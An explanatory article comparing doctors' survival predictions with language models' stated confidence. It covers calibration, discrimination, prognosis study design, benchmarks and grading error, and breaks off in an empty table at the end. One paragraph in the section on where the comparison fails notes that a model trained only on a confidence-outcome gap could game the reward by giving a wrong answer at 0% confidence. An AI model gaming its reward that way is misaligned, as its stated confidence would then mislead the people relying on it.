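# Testing Language Models' Stated Confidence with Methods from Clinical Prognosis Research

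## Doctors' survival estimates and language models' stated confidence

A survival estimate is a clinician's prediction of how long a patient will live, or of the chance that the patient will live to a given date. Stated confidence, which research papers usually call "verbalized confidence", is the probability a language model gives that its answer is correct. People act on both, and researchers can test both by recording the number, finding out what happened, and comparing the two over many cases. Researchers have studied survival estimates for longer. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* covers 17 studies with 4,511 clinician estimates of how long a patient would live, some of them from the 1980s. Work on language models' stated confidence goes back only to about 2022.

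American patients qualify for hospice care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, when their estimated life expectancy is six months or less. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, compared doctors' estimates with actual survival for patients at five hospice programmes in Chicago. For 130 days in 1996, the hospices told the researchers about each new patient, and the researchers phoned the referring doctor for a four-minute survey and asked how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave their estimates to the researchers, not to the patients, and a doctor may well tell a patient something different. The researchers then collected dates of death from public registries and the hospices, and found that most of the estimates were too long.

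Doctors can estimate survival in several ways, including as a single length of time, such as "about three months". *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports a study of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in which doctors and nurses predicted both the length of survival and the probability of surviving to certain time points. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) had oncologists estimate how long 90, 50 and 10% of similar patients would live. The probability is the form that resembles a model's percentage. A doctor who answers only "three months" doesn't say how sure she is, so there is no probability to check.

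### Asking a model for a percentage

The usual method is simply to ask the model for its confidence along with its answer. One prompt in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) requests only the model's best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". A script extracts the number, grades the answer and stores the pair. Current tests work in much the same way. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainty and 25 was the right figure for a blind guess.

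Researchers first got language models to state their confidence by giving them extra training. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, expected that a model's percentages would be meaningless without it. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, on about 10,000 arithmetic examples. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence level equal to GPT-3's actual success rate on that type of question. After training on addition and subtraction, the model gave percentages that still matched its success rate moderately well on other kinds of problem, including ones with several right answers.

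A year later Tian and colleagues found that for newer chat models, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking for a number was often enough. The stated numbers usually matched the success rate better than probabilities estimated from repeated samples of the model's answers. They also tried asking for the number in a second turn, asking for several guesses with a probability each, and offering phrases like "almost certain" in place of numbers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared a similar range of prompts, one of which showed the model its answer in a fresh session and asked how likely it was to be correct. They likened asking a model for its confidence to patients asking a doctor how confident he is that an operation will succeed. The models in these papers are now several generations old, though the way of asking has changed much less. AMIA's *Confidence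 Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (2026), a conference abstract, reports improvement as models evolve.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, list other signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it computes for each piece of text it produces, the agreement among repeated answers, and hedging words such as "probably". These signals measure different things. Lin and colleagues point out that the internal probabilities concern wording, so a claim that can be phrased in many ways may get a low probability in each phrasing even if the model is in no doubt about the claim. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can do well on internal probabilities and badly on stated ones, or the reverse. Only the stated number has a clear counterpart in the Chicago phone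 calls, where the researchers also had only the reply to work from.

### Matching the parts of the two studies

| Part of the study | Survival estimates | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Patient | Question |
| Forecaster | Doctor or nurse | Language model |
| Forecast | Probability of death by a given date | Probability that the answer is correct |
| Event | Death by that date | Correctness of the answer |
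| Finding the outcome | Follow-up through registries and records | Grading against an answer key |
| Make-up of the sample | Case mix | Question mix |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's stated confidence formally. For a question *x*, the model produces some reasoning *r*, an answer *a* and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. A checker *V* compares the answer with the reference and returns *z* = *V*(*x*, *a*), which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A validation study needs one pair (*c*, *z*) per case. For a patient, *c* is the doctor's estimated probability of death by a given date, and *z* is 1 if the patient has died by then and 0 otherwise. Because the pairs have the same form, the same statistics apply to doctors' estimates and models' stated confidence.

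The table omits a difference in what is being forecast. A doctor forecasts an event in the world, while a model in the usual test forecasts whether its own answer is right, which is closer to a doctor saying how sure they are of a diagnosis. A test that better matched prognosis would describe a case to the model and ask for the probability of an outside event, without first asking the model for an answer of its own.

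One test partly resembles a doctor's survival estimate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and current age. Each model had to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers did not check the guesses against individual deaths. They calculated the true probability from US Social Security life tables by adding up, for every age inside the window, the chance of living to that age multiplied by the chance of then dying at it. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, so a good forecaster has to admit a lot of uncertainty, as a doctor does. However, the model is still rating its own guess, and it is given only the person's age and sex, whereas a doctor at hospice referral has usually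 examined the patient.

### Where the match fails

Two doctors who assess the same patient are forecasting the same death. Two models that answer the same question may give different answers, one right and one wrong, and then they are forecasting different events. In ConfidenceBench the most accurate model got 82.7% of the questions right and a human volunteer got 70.5%. The questions were the same, but the event "my answer is correct" happened a good deal more often for one than for the other, and any comparison of their confidence has to allow for that. (Doctors are not pure spectators either, since their treatment affects how long the patient lives. But a doctor does not write the outcome down in the same breath as the forecast.)

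Because the model controls the answer, it could in principle make its forecasts come true. If training rewarded only a small gap between confidence and outcome, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. The training reward that Wang and colleagues describe prevents this by also rewarding correctness. The reward is *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at full confidence therefore scores 1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0.

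Researchers can also ask models to judge answers they did not write. Michael and colleagues gave models 2,000 ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false, and asked only how likely each one was to be correct. Every model therefore judged the same events, as doctors do. The models still tended to be overconfident, with stated confidence higher than the accuracy. This suggests that a bias toward their own answers explains at most part of their overconfidence. That bias may well contribute, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) argues. Its tests ask for a separate confidence in every answer option, including those the model would not have picked.

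When a doctor estimates how long a patient will survive, the researcher has to wait for the outcome and may lose track of some patients. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) come with answers, so grading a language model takes minutes. But those answers can leak into the text a model learns from, and the test then measures memory. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their own questions and kept them private. Grading is also open to errors that mostly don't arise when recording a death. Tian and colleagues needed a second language model to decide whether a free-text answer meant the same as the reference answer, and for one set of trivia questions they switched to a stronger grader because the first disagreed too often with a human.

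Because a patient dies only once, no study can establish that one particular patient had a 70% chance of dying by June. Prognosis researchers therefore have to pool patients and look at frequencies. A language model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier replies. Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, and if 35 of the 50 are right, the model's chance of answering that question correctly is about 70%. But repeats shouldn't be counted as if they were new questions. The three runs of ConfidenceBench produced 600 replies per model to only 200 questions, and a model that misinterprets a question once will probably do so in all three runs.

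### Discrimination, calibration and a worked example

Researchers judge a set of stated probabilities mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank the cases. Good discrimination means that a model tends to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, or that a doctor tends to give a higher probability of death by a given date to patients who die by then than to patients who survive. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the two in similar words.

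Calibration and correct ranking don't guarantee each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. Conversely, a doctor who predicts that every patient will live twice as long as they actually do still ranks the patients correctly, even though all her estimates are wrong.

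An invented example makes this concrete. A model answers 1,000 different questions, once each, and uses only two confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| 70% | 400 | 220 | 180 | 55% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The answers stated at 95% are right more often than those stated at 70%, so the stated confidence gives some indication of which answers to trust, but both figures are 15 percentage points too high. Real models' stated confidence is often not much more varied than in this two-value example. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models' replies on a scale from 0 to 100 cluster around a small set of round numbers, and that the vast majority can fall on two or three values. Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that models mostly stated multiples of 5 between 80 and 100%.

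### What language-model studies have already borrowed

No paper seems to have explicitly proposed that tests of language models adopt the design of a clinical prognosis study, but some tests already use methods from prognosis research, most visibly those with medical questions. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) collected confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and scored it with the AUROC, a measure of ranking, and the Brier score, an average squared error. The study treats the Brier score as its measure of calibration, which is slightly imprecise because, as Lin and colleagues note, the score also depends on how well the probabilities separate the cases. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) reports calibration, following TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, but notes that the guideline sets no threshold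 for acceptable miscalibration.

Machine learning and clinical statistics share some methods under different names. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrects stated confidence by fitting a logistic regression with a slope and a constant to its log-odds. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. Clinical statisticians fit the same kind of equation to check whether predictions are too extreme, and they report the slope itself as a result.

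*Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) comes closest to explicitly transferring a method from medicine to language models, though the method comes from clinical assessment rather than prognosis. Clinicians check whether a person's pattern of responses is interpretable before interpreting it, and the paper applies the same check to models' confidence. The paper had to correct its first version, in which every dramatic result came from values filled in by the analysis software rather than produced by a model.

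## How accurate and how optimistic doctors' survival estimates are

In the Chicago hospice study, 343 doctors gave survival estimates for 468 patients whose dates of death were available. Half of the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the patient's actual survival. By that standard, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. 46% of the patients died at least a month before the predicted date, and 13% died at least a month after it.

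The researchers had to leave out 51 patients who died before the hospice reported them and 66 whose doctors they reached only after the patient had died. These patients survived only a very short time, so leaving them out probably made the doctors look less optimistic than they were.

Christakis and Lamont also reported that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, but this figure does not describe the typical patient. They divided each estimate by the patient's actual survival and averaged the results, and patients who die within days dominate such an average. Suppose a doctor predicts that three patients will each live 30 days, and they live 5, 30 and 55 days. Her estimates are right on average, but the ratios are 6, 1 and about 0.5, with a mean of 2.5. Alexander and Christakis (2008), in *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts*, went back to the same Chicago cohort and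 reported a mean estimate of 106.6 days against a mean survival of 62.2 days, an overestimate by a factor of 1.7.

The 20% should be compared with what a well-informed doctor would achieve, because nobody can know the day of a death in advance. Stockler and colleagues found that survival among their patients with incurable cancer closely followed an exponential distribution, in which the time it takes for half of the remaining patients to die stays constant. Suppose each patient's survival follows such a distribution, and the doctor knows its median *m* exactly and gives that as the estimate. The chance of living longer than *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*m*). The estimate is within a third of actual survival if the patient lives between 0.75*m* and 1.5*m*, which has a probability of 2^(−0.75) − 2^(−1.5), or about 24%. About 41% of estimates would be too long and 35% too short.

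So a perfectly informed, unbiased doctor might do little better than the 20% in Chicago. (This assumes more variation in survival than there is among patients who closely resemble each other, so a good doctor could do better.) But an unbiased doctor would not make nearly four times as many errors in one direction as in the other, and that imbalance is the evidence of optimism. The imbalance remained when Christakis and Lamont accepted any estimate between half and double the actual survival: 34% were accurate, 55% too long and 11% too short. Researchers still use the narrower band, for example in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, so studies will keep reporting low accuracy whether or not doctors are biased.

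### Too long, but in roughly the right order

Glare, Virik and colleagues (2003), in *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients*, pooled 1,563 predictions from eight studies, including the cancer patients from Chicago. The median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29 days. Doctors were correct to within a week for 25% of patients and to within four weeks for 61%. They overestimated survival by at least four weeks for 27% and underestimated it by at least four weeks for 12%. Predictions were too long in seven of the eight studies, but the size of the error varied widely. The median prediction for the Chicago cancer patients was 77 days and their median survival was 24 days, compared with 42 and 32 days in the largest Italian study.

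Yet the predictions and the survival times had a rank correlation of 0.60, so patients with longer predictions tended to live longer. In a subset of 981 patients, the doctors' predictions alone explained 51% of the variation in survival (on a logarithmic scale). A statistical model built from symptoms, treatments and a score for daily functioning explained 35%. Adding such factors to the doctors' predictions raised the total only to 54%, so the doctors had evidently already taken most of that information into account. Glare and colleagues concluded that doctors discriminate well between patients but are poorly calibrated. However, predictions longer than six months had no predictive value.

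If doctors' errors were consistent, shortening every estimate by the same proportion would correct them. In a commentary printed with the Chicago study, the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes calculated that halving all the predictions would have made them slightly more accurate. Glare and colleagues found that patients typically lived 30% less than predicted, but they advised against multiplying estimates by 0.7. Their caution seems right because the eight studies differed so much. They also judged all eight to be at some risk of bias, and half to be at high risk.

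*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* is broader, with 42 studies and over 12,000 estimates for patients with any terminal illness. When clinicians chose from a list of survival categories, their accuracy ranged from 23% to 78% across studies. The number of categories explains little of that spread. Two studies with only two categories had accuracies of 78% and 32%, while one with seven categories reached 73%. When clinicians gave a length of time, the median estimate was too long in thirteen of the review's comparisons and too short in five.

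Two entries behind that count look wrong. The review's largest underestimate, 86 days, comes from 739 estimates by radiation oncologists, but *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* and another passage in the review both describe those estimates as overly optimistic. Another entry gives a median survival of 21 days, which is impossible because its interquartile range is 43 to 180 days. Glare and colleagues list the same study with a median of 120 days. Correcting both entries would leave the count unchanged, because the first would become an overestimate and the second an underestimate.

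The review found no profession that was reliably better at predicting survival. Of the seventeen studies that compared groups of clinicians, seven found no difference, and the others conflict. Oncologists and nurses were more accurate than general practitioners in one study, while in another general practitioners seemed slightly better than hospital doctors. Nurses did better than doctors at recognising that death was a day or two away, and doctors did better at three and six months. In a Chicago study, the most experienced quarter of doctors made fewer overestimates and fewer underestimates, but several other studies found no benefit from experience.

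Most of these studies are small. Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, used 98,187 care records from London, in which clinicians had entered a likely prognosis of "days", "weeks", "months" or "years". The entry was right for 62% of patients, too long for 23% and too short for 15%. Clinicians were right about 74% of the patients they gave days and 83% of those they gave years, but only 32% of those they gave weeks or months. The direction of the errors depended on the disease. Among cancer patients with a prognosis of "months", 39% died sooner than that and 23% lived longer. Among heart patients with the same prognosis, 24% died sooner and 49% lived longer. (The form did not define the categories, so the researchers had to set the boundaries themselves.)

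### Doctors who underestimate

A 2026 scoping review, *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, still describes clinicians' predictions as often inaccurate and overly optimistic, which fits hospice studies but not every setting. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, asked eight oncologists at a South Korean hospital how many weeks each of 200 outpatients had left. The oncologists underestimated survival for 43.5% of the patients and overestimated it for 23.0%.

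Four studies used roughly the same definition of accuracy, so their results are comparable with the benchmark calculated above. The Japanese figures come from a study of 2,036 patients summarised in *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*.

| Patients | Accurate | Too long | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, hospice referrals | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Japan, palliative care | 35% | 45% | 20% |
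| Sydney, new oncology referrals | 29% | 35% | 39% |
| South Korea, oncology outpatients | 33.5% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Benchmark: exact median, exponential survival | 24% | 41% | 35% |

The Sydney row is from Stockler and colleagues, whose published percentages add up to 103%. The oncologists' results were close to the benchmark, and exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist's middle estimate. Median survival was 12 months in Sydney, compared with 24 days in Chicago.

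The way the South Korean study selected its patients probably explains much of its oncologists' pessimism. Patients could enter only if their oncologist expected them to live less than a year, but 32% of them lived longer. For a patient who lived more than 18 months, any estimate under 12 months was too low by more than a third of the actual survival, so it had to count as an underestimate. These patients made up a good part of the group with underestimates, whose median survival was 19.7 months. Kim and colleagues also suggest that newer cancer drugs may have prolonged survival beyond what the oncologists expected from experience.

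The oncologists also rated their confidence in each estimate from 0 to 100%, which makes this study unusually close to a test of a language model's stated confidence. Their confidence was not significantly associated with accuracy (P = 0.359). Estimates with 40–60% confidence were accurate 35.1% of the time, and those with 70–100% confidence were accurate 31.4% of the time. These numbers alone don't show that the doctors were overconfident in the second group, because the question did not define how close an estimate had to be to count as right, and a doctor may have had a wider margin in mind. But a wider margin would not explain why more confident estimates were no more accurate. With eight doctors and 200 patients, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship but is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

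Intensive care provides a clearer case of pessimism. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) had nurses and doctors estimate the probability that each of 961 patients would survive 28 days. Among patients given a 0 to 60% chance, the survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher than predicted. Nurses, junior doctors and senior doctors all made this error, as did staff at different hospitals. A low estimate can lead doctors to withhold life support, so pessimism may do more harm in intensive care than optimism does in a hospice.

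### Asking about the same patients in two ways

The intensive-care staff gave probabilities, while doctors in most hospice studies estimate how long a patient will live. In *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn suggested that this difference may affect accuracy. Among the 1,757 seriously ill hospital patients with cancer they examined, doctors' average estimates of the chances of surviving two and six months were almost identical to actual survival. Zhong and Lynn suggested that doctors may predict the risk of death by a given date better than they predict its timing, or may make larger errors when every patient is very close to death. They could not distinguish between these explanations because the doctors had not estimated how long patients would live.

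Researchers asked for both in the second Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS2), the study of 1,833 cancer patients in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*. They recruited the patients from palliative care services at 27 sites in England and Wales between 2016 and 2018. An estimated 431 doctors and 777 nurses took part. A doctor and a nurse independently assessed each patient and answered three questions. They first chose between "days" (under two weeks), "weeks" (two to seven weeks) and "months+" (two months or more). They then chose one of ten narrower bands, from a week or less to more than 12 weeks. Finally, they gave the probability that the patient would be alive after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. If the doctor and nurse had chosen different broad categories, they discussed the patient and agreed on one. The researchers obtained dates of death from national records.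 Median survival was 45 days.

| Actual survival | Predicted days | Predicted weeks | Predicted months+ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived days | 154 | 215 | 36 | 405 |
| Lived weeks | 28 | 321 | 252 | 601 |
| Lived months+ | 6 | 160 | 659 | 825 |
| All | 188 | 696 | 947 | 1,831 |

The agreed category was right for 1,134 patients (61.9%), too long for 503 and too short for 194. Clinicians put 51.7% of patients in the longest category, and 45.1% of all patients lived that long. They put 10.3% in the shortest category, "days", and 22.1% of all patients died within that time. These figures suggest that the clinicians were clearly optimistic.

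The probabilities give a different impression.

| Survival to | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average probability | 95.5% | 90.6% | 83.2% | 73.1% | 58.2% | 43.1% |
| Nurses' average probability | 96.4% | 91.6% | 84.5% | 74.1% | 59.8% | 45.0% |
| Patients alive | 97.5% | 94.1% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 43.2% |

The doctors' average estimate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual figure at 60 days and slightly too low at the earlier dates. On average, they gave patients a 27% chance of dying within 15 days, which was about right, but doctors and nurses together put only 10% of the same patients in the "days" category.

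The comparison is imperfect. The probability question always came last, and the analysis starts "months+" at 56 days rather than 60, so the observed shares differ slightly (45.1% and 43.2%). The broad categories were also chosen jointly, while individuals gave the probabilities. That difference does not explain the gap, though, because doctors answering the ten-band question alone also put 51% of patients above eight weeks, while 45% lived that long.

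These results need not contradict each other. A clinician who picks a category gives the outcome she considers most likely, but not how likely it is. Suppose ten patients each have a 70% chance of living two months, and a doctor knows this. She will put all ten in "months+", and about three will die sooner. All her errors will be overestimates, even though she knew each patient's chances. If a researcher asks her for probabilities instead, she will say 70% for each patient, which is about the proportion who will survive two months.

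The PiPS2 figures fit this explanation well. Of the 947 patients whom clinicians placed in "months+", 69.6% lived two months or more, as did 18.8% of the other 884. A clinician who gave each patient their group's percentage as the probability of living that long would sort the patients the same way, with 51.7% in the longest category. Her average probability would be 45.1%, which matches the share who actually lived two months or more. In each of the three categories, the outcome clinicians predicted was also the most common.

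The narrower bands give another reason to doubt that optimism fully explains the doctors' errors. Doctors chose "one week or less" for 122 patients, but 251 died within a week. They chose "more than 12 weeks" for 554 patients, but 634 lived that long. If doctors were generally optimistic, they would have chosen "more than 12 weeks" too often. It looks more like they named a typical survival time for each patient, which makes their answers less spread out than the real survival times.

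The clinicians' beliefs may still have been biased. A hopeful doctor might move borderline patients into the longer category, and the totals can't rule that out. But too many predictions in the longer categories are not enough to show optimism. The same problem can arise with a language model. If a model has to say whether each of 1,000 patients will live or die, and most are more likely to live, it may answer "live" almost every time. A count of the answers would then look optimistic even if the model's probabilities were correct.

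Matching averages also don't show that each stated probability is right. Imagine that doctors give half of their patients an 80% chance of survival and the other half 20%, while the true rates are 60% and 40%. The average prediction and the overall survival rate are both 50%, but every individual probability is wrong by 20 points. The PiPS2 researchers similarly said that their close match might reflect the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people's errors cancel out. The averages Zhong and Lynn reported have the same limitation. Boeck and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes at each level of stated probability, so they could identify where predictions in intensive care were too pessimistic.

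Earlier evidence in favour of probabilities is weaker than it may seem. The 2016 review suggested that they might be slightly more accurate than lengths of time, partly on the basis of a study with 127 patients. That study counted a probability as correct if the clinician gave at least a 70% chance of survival and the patient survived, or at most 30% and the patient died. This differs greatly from testing whether a length of time was nearly right, so the two accuracy figures aren't really comparable.

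The Chicago doctors also answered several kinds of question about the same patients, giving a single best estimate of survival, probabilities of survival to five dates, and the estimate they would tell the patient. The estimates they would tell patients averaged 116.1 days, against 106.6 for the single best estimates. Alexander and Christakis report that the probabilities were the least biased and the estimates for patients the most, but that even the probabilities were too optimistic. This ranking deserves some caution because the estimate they call most biased has the value closest to neutral. They measured bias with a parameter for which 0.5 means no preference between overestimating and underestimating, and on the simpler of two versions the values were 0.20 for the probabilities, 0.22 for the single best estimate and 0.35 for the estimate doctors would tell the patient.

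The wording of a question can also change how many deaths clinicians anticipate. A common screening question asks whether the clinician would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 groups of patients, found that this question identified 69% of those who died. In PiPS2, doctors picked the one-week band for only 37% of the patients who died within a week. The time spans are too different for a direct comparison, but the wording probably accounts for some of the gap, since a death can be unsurprising even when it isn't the most likely outcome.

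### Hope, selection and noise

The most familiar explanation for doctors' optimism is their attachment to patients. In another commentary on the Chicago study, the hospice medical director Julia Smith wrote that doctors who have known patients for a long time "hate to admit that death is near". She described a woman with breast cancer who went into shock and was put on a ventilator in intensive care the night after Smith, trying not to frighten her, had avoided discussing resuscitation. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, the article to which Zhong and Lynn were responding, distinguishes the estimate a doctor forms privately from the one the doctor tells the patient, and hope could affect either.

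There is limited evidence for the popular idea that doctors overestimate survival because they are attached to their patients. Christakis and Lamont found more errors among doctors who had known the patient longer, but each additional year raised the odds of an estimate that was too short by 12%, and hope would make estimates too long. In the later analysis of the same cohort, neither the length of the relationship nor the number of recent contacts predicted how optimistic a doctor was. Doctors who described themselves as optimists were no more biased than the rest. In PiPS2, the doctors' attachment to a patient was the same whichever question they were answering, so attachment alone cannot explain why their estimates looked optimistic when given as categories but not when given as probabilities.

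Selection at referral can push the errors in either direction. Smith noted that patients often enter hospice in a crisis and do not live long beyond it, so a hospice study will include many people who are dying faster than anyone expected a few weeks earlier. The South Korean entry rule had the opposite effect because it excluded patients with long estimates. Selection can also make doctors look more mistaken than they were. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* describes Dutch patients who qualified for care because a physician expected them to live less than 90 days. That estimate was an upper limit, and 87.6% of the patients died within it, so their median survival of only 15 days does not show that the physicians were very optimistic.

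Random error in estimates matters most when survival is short, because an estimate for a patient with five days left can be too short by at most five days but too long by months. Even a doctor with no preference for good news will therefore tend to overestimate the survival of patients who die soonest and underestimate that of patients who live longest. Kim and colleagues found this pattern. Median survival was 2.1 months among patients whose survival the oncologists overestimated and 19.7 months among those whose survival they underestimated. Sorting patients by how long they lived will produce such a contrast whenever forecasts are imperfect, so it provides little evidence about bias.

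It is fairer to group patients by predicted survival, because the doctor doesn't know the actual survival when making the prediction. If the predictions were unbiased medians, about half of the patients in each group would outlive their predictions. For predictions of up to six months, Glare and colleagues found that no more than one in four did. Random error in individual estimates doesn't easily explain such a large shortfall across that whole range, and neither does the choice of error band, because this check doesn't use one. So some of the optimism in the older studies of terminal cancer was probably real, though late referral may account for part of it.

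Hope is a more convincing explanation for optimism when forecasters have a personal stake in the result. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports the probabilities that researchers gave for the success of their own trials. On average, they gave a 59.6% chance of achieving the main scientific result, and 43.3% of the trials achieved it. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, and 13.4% did. Asking for probabilities clearly did not remove their optimism. By contrast, the PiPS2 doctors, whose average probabilities were very close to the truth, had known the patient for less than a week in two thirds of cases.

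## Recording an estimate and following it to its outcome

In a prospective study such as PiPS2, researchers choose the cases and record the forecasts before anyone can know the outcomes, then follow each case until its outcome is clear. A test of a language model's stated confidence has the same steps, and each can go wrong in ways that prognosis researchers already know about.

### Choosing cases and fixing time zero

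Eligibility for PiPS2 depended only on facts available at enrolment, such as a recent referral to palliative care, so nothing that happened later could affect who was in the study. The study included 223 patients who lacked the capacity to consent.

Benchmarks built from past events can easily break this rule. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that one such test, Hindcast, keeps only prediction-market questions on which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. That leaves out most of the surprises. A hospice study that enrolled only patients whose deaths everyone had expected would flatter its doctors in the same way. For their own benchmark, FABench, an AI agent searches news and calendars from before a chosen date for events that are still pending. (They acknowledge that outcomes were visible during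 the writing of some questions in the first release.)

Time zero is when the forecast becomes final and follow-up begins. The PiPS2 researchers counted survival from the day the patient consented, and clinicians gave their estimates shortly afterwards. A long delay would have let the clinicians watch the patient decline before answering. Patients who died in the meantime would have had no estimate, as happened in Chicago.

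FABench's time zero is 1 July 2026. One of its 287 questions is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The second quarter had already ended by 1 July, but the statistics office did not publish the figure until 13 August, so nobody could look it up. The outcome must be published after time zero, but the event itself may happen earlier.

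### Asking for the number

The PiPS2 clinicians looked optimistic when they chose a category and nearly unbiased when they gave probabilities, so the way researchers ask for an estimate can change whether it appears biased. With language models, the way researchers ask can also change which of two measures of confidence looks better.

Researchers often compare stated confidence with token confidence, the probability that a model computes for the text of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this comparison depends on the measurement protocol, using all 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured token confidence. In one version that text was the question alone,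 and in another it was the full prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability.

With the bare question, the expected calibration errors of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the full prompt changed that difference by 0.287, almost as much as the difference itself. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which measure appeared better calibrated. The average token confidence for the same answers rose from 15% to 73%. Because a different prompt could reverse the result, a paper that reports which measure was better calibrated also needs to give the exact prompts.

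The stated percentages stayed the same throughout this comparison, so it does not show that they are unstable. Kim and Kang tested their stability separately by giving the models ready-made answers to rate. On trivia questions, confidence in a correct answer was 11 points higher when the researchers supplied its standard form rather than the first listed accepted alternative. Across all the question sets, a correct answer received only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. *Calibration Is Not Enough* proposes routinely checking for this sort of problem by giving a model the same answer under several equivalent prompts and reporting how much its confidence varies.

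Testers also have to decide whether to ask for an estimate before or after the model works on the question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) did both with two models. Before attempting a problem, each model estimated its chance of solving it. The model then attempted the problem and rated its answer. The table gives the expected calibration errors, where lower is better.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Claude Sonnet 4.6 before | Claude Sonnet 4.6 after |
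|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Solving the problem first made little difference for trivia and helped both models in mathematics. But it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly worse on logic puzzles, where its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. Kale's limit of 450 tokens (a few hundred words) per reply may also have contributed, because it could have cut off some longer solutions.

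The right moment to record an estimate depends on its use. A system that decides whether to pass a question to a stronger model needs an estimate before work on the question starts, while a user reading an answer needs the estimate for that answer. The two estimates have different time zeros, like those a doctor makes from the referral letter and after examining the patient, so a tester shouldn't pool them.

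### Deciding whether the answer was right

The national death records behind PiPS2 are rarely wrong about whether someone has died, and the people who registered the deaths did not know the doctors' predictions. Automated grading of a model's answers is much less dependable. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as right if it matched an accepted answer or if one contained the other. Requiring an exact match instead lowered accuracy on the same answers by almost 11 points on average, which raised apparent overconfidence by the same amount.

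Many testers now use a second language model to grade answers. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and mistakenly accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the grader marks 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* of them as right. A perfectly calibrated model would then appear overconfident when its stated confidence is above 50% and underconfident when it is below 50%.

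| Stated confidence | Actually right | Marked right | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
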